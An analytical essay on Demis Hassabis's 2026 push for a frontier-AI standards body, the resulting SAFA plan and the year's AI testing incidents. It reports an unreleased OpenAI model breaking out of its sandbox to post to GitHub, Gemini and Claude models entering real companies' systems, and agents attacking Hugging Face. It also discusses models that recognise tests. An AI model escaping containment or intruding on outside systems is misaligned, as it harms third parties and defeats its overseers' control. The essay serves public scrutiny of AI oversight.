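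A regulator is "captured" when it serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. People worry that this could happen to the standards body in two ways. It might be lenient with the big laboratories, as critics say FINRA is with big brokers, or so demanding that smaller companies couldn't keep up. Axios observed that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while most start-ups don't.

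Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called the proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry racing ahead regardless of the harm. In September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Gomez competes with those laboratories, but he doesn't seem to oppose safety rules themselves. He wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. Cohere later signed an international declaration in Paris that included independent testing.

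Hassabis's plan partly answers this. Companies below the frontier would be exempt, the open-source community would have seats on the board, and any organisation could become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model. This should protect most start-ups, but one that is about to catch up with Google would have to deal with the new rules just as it became a serious competitor. That is hard to avoid if its model is as dangerous as Google's, but it is a reason to make the testing free for small companies.

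An independent majority would help prevent leniency, but few experts are truly independent. The Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned after about three months. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a laboratory, hope to work for one or depend on one for access. Excluding them all would make the body less competent, so it should probably admit some of them, publish their interests and bar them from voting on their former employers' models.

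### What the tests could miss

Safety tests can miss problems that testers don't think to look for. A week after Hassabis published his essay, Kahn reported that OpenAI had discovered problems its existing evaluations hadn't caught. An unreleased model had received conflicting instructions about where to post the result of an experiment, and one of them was to post it on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model couldn't reach GitHub from its sandbox, the closed environment OpenAI was running it in, so it spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, broke out and posted the result. OpenAI concluded that it had to monitor an agent's behaviour over a whole task, because a series of steps can be harmful even when each step looks harmless.

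Even a test for the right thing leaves room for doubt. Suppose the staff give Kestrel 1,000 simulated jobs and it never sabotages one. If it actually sabotaged 0.3 percent of jobs, the chance of seeing no sabotage would be

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percent. So they can't confidently rule out a rate of 3 in 1,000. If customers gave Kestrel a million jobs a day, that would mean 3,000 acts of sabotage daily. The calculation also assumes that Kestrel behaves the same way in tests as it does at work, which is doubtful for models that can recognise a test.

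Hassabis's quarterly updates are a sensible response. After an incident like OpenAI's, the body could write a test for it and run that test on every laboratory's next model, so that each company learns from the others' accidents. This works well for dangers that first appear on a small scale, but it wouldn't help with dangers that first appear as catastrophes, and for those the slowdown clause matters more than the tests.

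### The slowdown clause

Hassabis wrote that the framework could become stricter if the situation were serious enough, and that this could include coordinating a slowdown among the Frontier Labs "if deemed necessary". He mentioned the slowdown in only part of one sentence, and didn't say who would decide it was necessary, on what evidence, how long it would last or what would happen to a lab that refused.

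It is still a significant change from January, when he thought a pause needed the whole world's agreement. In July he asked for agreement only among the Frontier Labs. A foreign laboratory could qualify as one, but an American body would have little power over it if it didn't sell in the United States. He seems to have accepted that a slowdown by most of the leading companies would have some value.

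A standards body could collect the laboratories' promises to slow down, but under Hassabis's plan it would see models only shortly before release. A laboratory could therefore break its promise and secretly train a new model for months, and he didn't propose putting inspectors in data centres to catch this.

Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) noted that some influential researchers had recently published "Plan A", which calls for international coordination to delay superintelligence. Delay is the purpose of their plan, but Hassabis treated it as an emergency measure. That is odd if he is right that the field isn't giving itself enough time. Perhaps he thought that an administration so wary of regulation would reject any plan that began with a slowdown.

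### Supporting Amodei, and the remark about wrong regulation

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow frontier development. Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, replied the same day that it "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through. NDTV (2026) reported that Hassabis linked the essay to his own proposal for a standards body.

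Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, whether or not anyone else did the same. The evaluators could check Anthropic's safety measures, report incidents and assess models during training. Assessing models that early would fill one of the biggest gaps in Hassabis's plan, under which evaluators would wait until a model was nearly ready for release. Hassabis didn't promise in his post that Google would follow. He may no longer have had the authority to make that promise, but Sundar Pichai and Koray Kavukcuoglu did.

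Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the Bletchley summit and now advises Anthropic, also supported Amodei. He said that voluntary testing before release "was right for 2023. It isn't enough now." His criticism applies to the opening stage of Hassabis's plan, which is also voluntary. Yoshua Bengio had made a similar criticism in July. He understood the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

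In October Hassabis seemed to move the other way. He told WSJ Magazine that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", which The Free Press Journal took as an argument against writing rules before people understand the technology better. The remark doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular rule is wrong, though it is hard to dispute if "wrong" means harmful enough to outweigh the benefits. Having no rules can also be a mistake, and under uncertainty you have to compare the two. An extinction would be irreversible, whereas governments can repeal a clumsy law, though they are often slow to do so.

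In Dublin the same month, Hassabis said he wanted a framework for testing critical parts of AI systems that could adapt quickly, which he thought ordinary regulation would struggle to do. He added that even researchers did not fully agree on what the risks were or how big, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). So he probably objects to detailed laws that fix today's tests in place, not to all binding rules. A legislature could satisfy him by requiring companies to pass whatever tests the standards body currently uses. That would also be regulation, and his own plan would need something like it in its compulsory stage. His position would be clearer if he named a law he would support. At the Dublin summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said plainly that the industry needed laws and had to get over its "allergy" to regulation.

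### What existed by December 2026

Hassabis had wanted the body to be running before the end of the year. By early December there was no reliable report that it had opened, and the version being prepared lacked the federal oversight he had proposed.

In July, the White House chief of staff was reviewing a plan for a self-regulatory body under the SEC, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, Bloomberg reported. But the draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), attributed the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government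 did any more.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to set up the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

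SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, work out how companies should keep their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it should test models itself or how it would share the work with CAISI, and they hadn't explained how it would enforce anything. They expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round.

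The loss of federal oversight strengthens the objections to Hassabis's plan. The SEC oversees FINRA, but SAFA would answer to the companies that created it. A slowdown agreed between three competitors without government involvement would also look much more like the cartel that Gomez described. The working group's suggested science advisers included Paul Christiano, although he sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by the same three companies and Microsoft, warned that companies and politicians sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation.

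On 29 September, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed a separate, voluntary accord with the White House, under which each monitors its own models with help from an outside auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates officials set when they met the signatories on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for keeping its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for these controls, and it will "aim" to have had an independent board committee review its compliance.

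Unlike the body Hassabis asked for, the accord has no shared tests, no common threshold for the frontier and no means of coordinating a slowdown. But it includes Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed the federal version, and it has deadlines. The two schemes could eventually work together if SAFA certified the auditors that companies hire under the accord. But each company is due to have chosen an auditor by the end of December, probably before SAFA has decided what standard auditors must meet.

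Hassabis was still campaigning on 4 December, when he was the most prominent technology figure to back the Dumfries House Principles, guidelines that King Charles launched at Buckingham Palace. They call for developers and deployers to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but their backers didn't intend them to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Supporting them therefore commits a company to very little.

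### What the plan would cost Google

The parts of the July plan differ greatly in how much they would cost Google.

| Part of the plan | Likely cost to Google | When it would start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping to fund the body | Small for a company of Alphabet's size | At once |
| Publishing model cards and funding safety research | Small, because Google already does both | At once, but only encouraged |
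| Review up to 30 days before release | Perhaps a short delay, which Google could refuse | At once |
| Tests that laboratories haven't seen | Results that Google couldn't prepare for | "Eventually" |
| Passing the tests to deploy in the US | A late or blocked product | When the tests have proved themselves |
| A coordinated slowdown | Possibly very large | "If deemed necessary" |

Hassabis gave figures for the less demanding parts of the proposal, such as 30 days and quarterly updates, but no dates or triggers for the more demanding ones. This is partly reasonable, because it would be foolish to make companies pass tests that don't work yet. He could still have proposed a date by which the board had to vote on making the tests compulsory.

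A slowdown might also have suited Google in July. In the week Hassabis published the essay, Bloomberg reported that Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro again because it didn't do well enough on some coding tests. A company that has fallen behind loses less from a slowdown than the leaders do, and may get a chance to catch up. But Hassabis had talked about slowing down near AGI since 2022, when DeepMind was among the leaders. Google's troubles in the summer of 2026 therefore can't explain the idea, though they may have made it easier for Google to accept.

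The opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang is some evidence that the plan would have had a real effect, since they would have had little reason to fight a powerless body. However, Google hadn't signed the Paris declaration when Canada announced its support in November. OpenAI and Anthropic had, which committed them to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google may have had legal or political reasons, as neither the American nor the Chinese government had signed. Still, it passed up a chance to commit publicly to much of what Hassabis says every frontier laboratory should do.

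Without waiting for SAFA, Google could give an outside group 30 days with its next flagship model, let the group write tests that Google hasn't seen, and promise in advance to publish the results and postpone the release if the model failed. That group could be the auditor Google is due to hire by 31 December, if Google allowed it to publish.

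## How Hassabis spoke about the 2026 hacking incidents

In May 2026 a Gemini model got into the computer systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking skills run by Irregular, an Israeli firm that evaluates models for several AI laboratories. The model was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company inside a closed environment. But the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the environment had an internet connection that Irregular hadn't intended. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model used basic methods and stopped after identifying the companies as real.

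Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also entered outside systems during tests in 2026. Google's case should be the best evidence of Hassabis's motives, because it is the only one in which he had a commercial reason to say little.

### Who told the public, and when

Google discovered the break-ins in July, according to AFP's *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026). TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reported that Google said Irregular had told it about them in late July. Google publicly confirmed the break-ins on Friday 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had found out about them.

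The other three companies' cases were public by then. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the best-known one, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the date for Anthropic. Meta commented on its case in August, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, which doesn't give the exact day.

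| Company | What happened | When it became public | Who disclosed it first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face, the victim |
| Anthropic | Models entered three organisations' systems in tests going back to April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | A similar incident linked to Irregular | August | Meta |
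| Google | A Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |

Anthropic is the fairest comparison with Google, because Irregular also tested its models and says it notified all the relevant laboratories in late July. Anthropic told the public before the month ended. Google said nothing publicly for at least seven weeks, and then spoke because a newspaper had asked.

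Google said it hadn't needed to announce anything because the model hadn't acted against its training and the safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It also said the model had done no damage and compared the episode with a bug bounty, as Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reported. Google had told the three companies and the federal authorities.

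In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for weaknesses in its systems and rewards those who report any. The comparison fits what Google did afterwards, when it made sure the three companies knew, but not the break-ins themselves, which the companies hadn't agreed to. The claim about safety checks is also generous. The closed environment failed to keep the model offline, and the damage was limited because the model stopped, though it had already broken in by then.

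Irregular's spokesperson offered a better defence, saying this was "the same issue that was already reported". By August the laboratories knew what had gone wrong and could fix it, so Google's silence probably didn't leave other laboratories exposed. But it misled everyone else, because until 18 September anyone following the news could reasonably have thought that this had happened only to Google's competitors.

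Google's silence is a little odd, since its case compares well with the others. ETV Bharat noted that Anthropic's Claude carried on after detecting that it was inside real companies' systems, whereas Gemini stopped. Google could have published that in August as a fairly encouraging result. Perhaps its staff really did think the matter too minor to announce, or perhaps they thought that no amount of detail would make up for a headline about Google's AI hacking three companies. I know of no evidence that rules out either explanation.

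### What he could have known in July

Hassabis called AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots" in an interview that Axios published on 14 July, before any of the cases in the table became public. Irregular didn't send its notice about Gemini until later that month, so he can't have learned about Gemini from it by then. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July. He therefore seems to have meant what models were able to do, not anything they had done. He had used almost the same phrase in May about Anthropic's Mythos.

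None of the news reports establishes when Hassabis heard about the Gemini break-ins. He was still chief executive of Google DeepMind when Irregular notified Google, so he probably heard soon afterward, though this is a guess.

On 12 September, Hassabis welcomed Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down, which came with a commitment to let outside evaluators report incidents at Anthropic. Google's own incident stayed secret for six more days. If Hassabis knew about it, he was praising a plan for more openness while his company kept quiet. If he didn't, Google had left its chief scientist uninformed for weeks about something central to his work on AGI. Google could clear this up by saying who decided not to publish.

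### The speech in Dublin

Hassabis spoke at an AI summit in Dublin on 14 October, almost four weeks after the Gemini case became public. He called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" and said they "aren't that major" because the systems behind them "aren't that powerful yet". The Indian Express quoted him as saying the incidents could become major "looking into next year and the next couple years" unless the industry, individual companies and governments did more to secure the systems.

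Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* quotes Hassabis as saying that AI systems are "not healthy yet". The word "healthy" makes the claim stranger and more alarming, but it is probably a mishearing of "powerful", which fits the rest of the sentence and appears in the other reports.

This was measured talk in several respects. Hassabis described the harm so far as small, which was accurate on the published facts, and warned that it could grow. He also gave a rough period, which he doesn't do when he calls the risk of catastrophe "non-zero". But nobody could score the forecast for calibration, because "could" fits any probability above zero, and if 2027 and 2028 pass without serious harm, he can say that companies did the extra work. He could have given a probability for a specific event, such as an AI agent acting outside its instructions and shutting down a hospital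 or a power grid by the end of 2028.

He was right not to take much comfort from the minor incidents. The four companies have disclosed roughly ten between them. Suppose each had a 10 percent chance of doing serious damage, independently of the others. The chance that all ten would turn out to be minor is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about one in three. So ten minor incidents are quite compatible with one in ten being serious, even if the systems never get any more powerful.

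### Why the damage was small

Google and Hassabis explained the lack of damage differently. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, emphasised that the model had stopped in all three cases. If it stopped because of good training, a more powerful model with the same training might stop too. Hassabis attributed the lack of damage to the model's weakness, which would mean that the same mistake with a more powerful model would do more harm.

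His explanation is the less flattering one for Google, which suggests he was sincere. But it doesn't fit the Gemini case very well. The model needed only basic methods to get in, and it could presumably have done some damage once inside, but it did none because it stopped. Weakness may explain more about other cases, though Hassabis didn't distinguish between them in the remarks reporters quoted.

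His description of current systems was also calmer than Google's own documents. A day earlier, Google had published safety material on Gemini 4 Argon, saying it couldn't rule out that the model, without its safeguards, was approaching the critical level for cyberattacks. Both accounts can be true, because Argon is newer than the model in the May test, and approaching a level isn't the same as reaching it. Still, someone who heard only the speech would have been less worried than someone who read the documents.

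Neither NDTV nor The Indian Express quotes Hassabis mentioning Gemini, though he may have done so in a part of the session they didn't use. NDTV's *AI Could Cause Major Security Incidents In 2 Years* reported that he wanted new models tested offline first, "after other companies' models escaped" their closed environments, but "other companies" is the reporter's phrase and not necessarily his. If he didn't mention Gemini, he described an industry problem accurately but let the audience overlook that it was also Google's. Adding that one of the models was Gemini would have fixed this and made the warning more persuasive, because nobody could have taken it for a complaint about competitors.

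### Borrowing from biology and nuclear power

Hassabis said in Dublin that there was "a lot of work to do" to adopt the practices that biology and the nuclear sector use to secure critical systems. Biology laboratories, for example, use sealed rooms and filtered air to contain dangerous viruses. In the May test, the containment had a gap, and Google ended up depending on the model's behaviour instead.

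Testing offline would have prevented the Gemini break-ins, since the model would have had no way to reach a real company. But people will use these agents online, so an offline test can't show everything an agent would do with a connection. A source told Sabin that such evaluations typically use the internet, and that the laboratories and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards. Hassabis asked only that offline tests come first, which seems sensible. Testers could then see how a model behaved offline before giving it limited internet access.

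Cybernews reported that he also wanted to "asymmetrically power the defenders" by giving them new models before general release, so they could find and fix weak points in software. Google was already doing this with Argon. Early access should help defenders against criminals who use AI, but it would help less with a badly sealed test, because the model being tested is usually newer than anything the defenders have.

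Nuclear regulators also expect power plants to report faults that hurt nobody, because a near miss can reveal a weakness before it causes an accident. By that standard, "no damage" was a poor reason for Google to stay silent. Hassabis's analogy therefore supports prompt disclosure, though the reports from Dublin don't mention him drawing that conclusion.

### Brad Smith at the same summit

Brad Smith of Microsoft sounded more troubled, saying that rogue AI behaviour had made 2026 a "sobering year". Before the summit he told journalists that AI needed "real and effective safety standards" like those in other industries. According to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'*, Microsoft's first recommendation was built-in "safety brakes" that would let people stop or slow an AI system, particularly where it controls critical infrastructure.

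This doesn't mean Smith was better calibrated. "Sobering" describes how the year felt to him, and he could use the word whether or not the incidents were major. Hassabis made claims about how serious the incidents were and when they might get worse, and people can dispute both. Smith also risked less by giving a tough speech about rogue agents than the chair of Google DeepMind would have, because Microsoft isn't one of the four companies in the table.

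The two men differed more on who should act. Smith wanted legislators to set binding rules for the companies. Hassabis wanted a certification process that was "proportionate with the risks as we see it" and could change quickly. It isn't clear whom he meant by "we". Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, was blunter than either man. She told reporters that competition was keeping companies from spending enough time and resources on testing their models, and that the EU had asked all the major companies what safety measures they had in place.

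### The prime minister's warning about self-improving AI

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, phoned Hassabis and Amodei on Saturday 28 November. He pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research and how worried they were about the pace of progress, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Two days later, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control.

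Hassabis shared the statement on X that evening, which was already 1 December in China. According to the Chinese translation in 凤凰网科技's *AI或逼近自我进化临界点，英国首相划出红线，谷歌DeepMind CEO表态支持* (2026), he wrote that human oversight and adaptable standards for safety and security were essential as AI development accelerated, to manage the risks and realise AI's potential. He added that he looked forward to working with governments to find the right balance. A second Chinese report, IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026), gives much the same account. Both reports call him chief executive, a post he no longer held.

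Hassabis endorsed a strong warning by sharing the statement, but his own words were milder. In the Chinese versions he doesn't repeat the phrase "tipping point" or say whether he thinks one is close, although Burnham had just asked him almost that question. One of Burnham's four principles was that developers should be open about what they know and "quick to report incidents". Google had not reported quickly in the summer, and Hassabis could have used the post to say that it would do so next time.

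Burnham based his warning on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. It added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute was cautious, but it still told readers what it believed, how sure it was and what evidence was missing. Burnham said that it was not "all doom" and that he didn't want to be alarmist. So Hassabis could speak just as moderately and still say much more than he does.

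That Monday, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Six weeks may not achieve much, and the announcement was good publicity, but Anthropic gave up time in a race without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Hassabis's post committed Google to nothing, though as chair he couldn't have ordered a delay himself.

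### Whether his words kept up with the evidence

In June 2023 Hassabis said in London that the high uncertainty about AI called for the precautionary principle and "exceptional care" (Davies (2023), in *Google's DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis calls for 'guardrails' in AI*). Two years later he named two worries, the misuse of powerful systems and the lack of guardrails on autonomous ones (Eadicicco and Stewart (2025), in *Google’s DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*). The second worry, which he raised about a year before the Gemini test, describes fairly well what went wrong in 2026.

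He was most forceful in July 2026, when he proposed the standards body. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* put his appeal in its headline, along with his description of the present as a "precious window before AGI arrives". Alongside the proposal, he gave Axios his warning about open-source models, with its 18-month horizon. So up to that point his warnings did become stronger and more specific as models improved.

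Hassabis's warnings did not get stronger after July, although the evidence did. Models had by then broken into real organisations, one of them several times, and he went from calling the incidents "warning shots" to calling them "early warning shots" that "aren't that major". The news was worse by the end of November, when Burnham said that AI tools had helped someone carry out a cyberattack that forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may reflect better detection, and people using AI to attack a ministry is a different problem from a model getting out of a test. Even so, Hassabis's post that evening was less specific than his July interview.

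Hassabis's wording may have stayed level because the incidents only confirmed what he already believed. He had been warning about poorly controlled agents since at least 2025, and someone who expects an event shouldn't change his mind much when it happens. But his wording would also have stayed level if he had become more worried and didn't want to draw attention to Gemini. Readers could tell these explanations apart if he said what he had expected by now and whether the break-ins were better or worse than that. He already does this with his dates for AGI.
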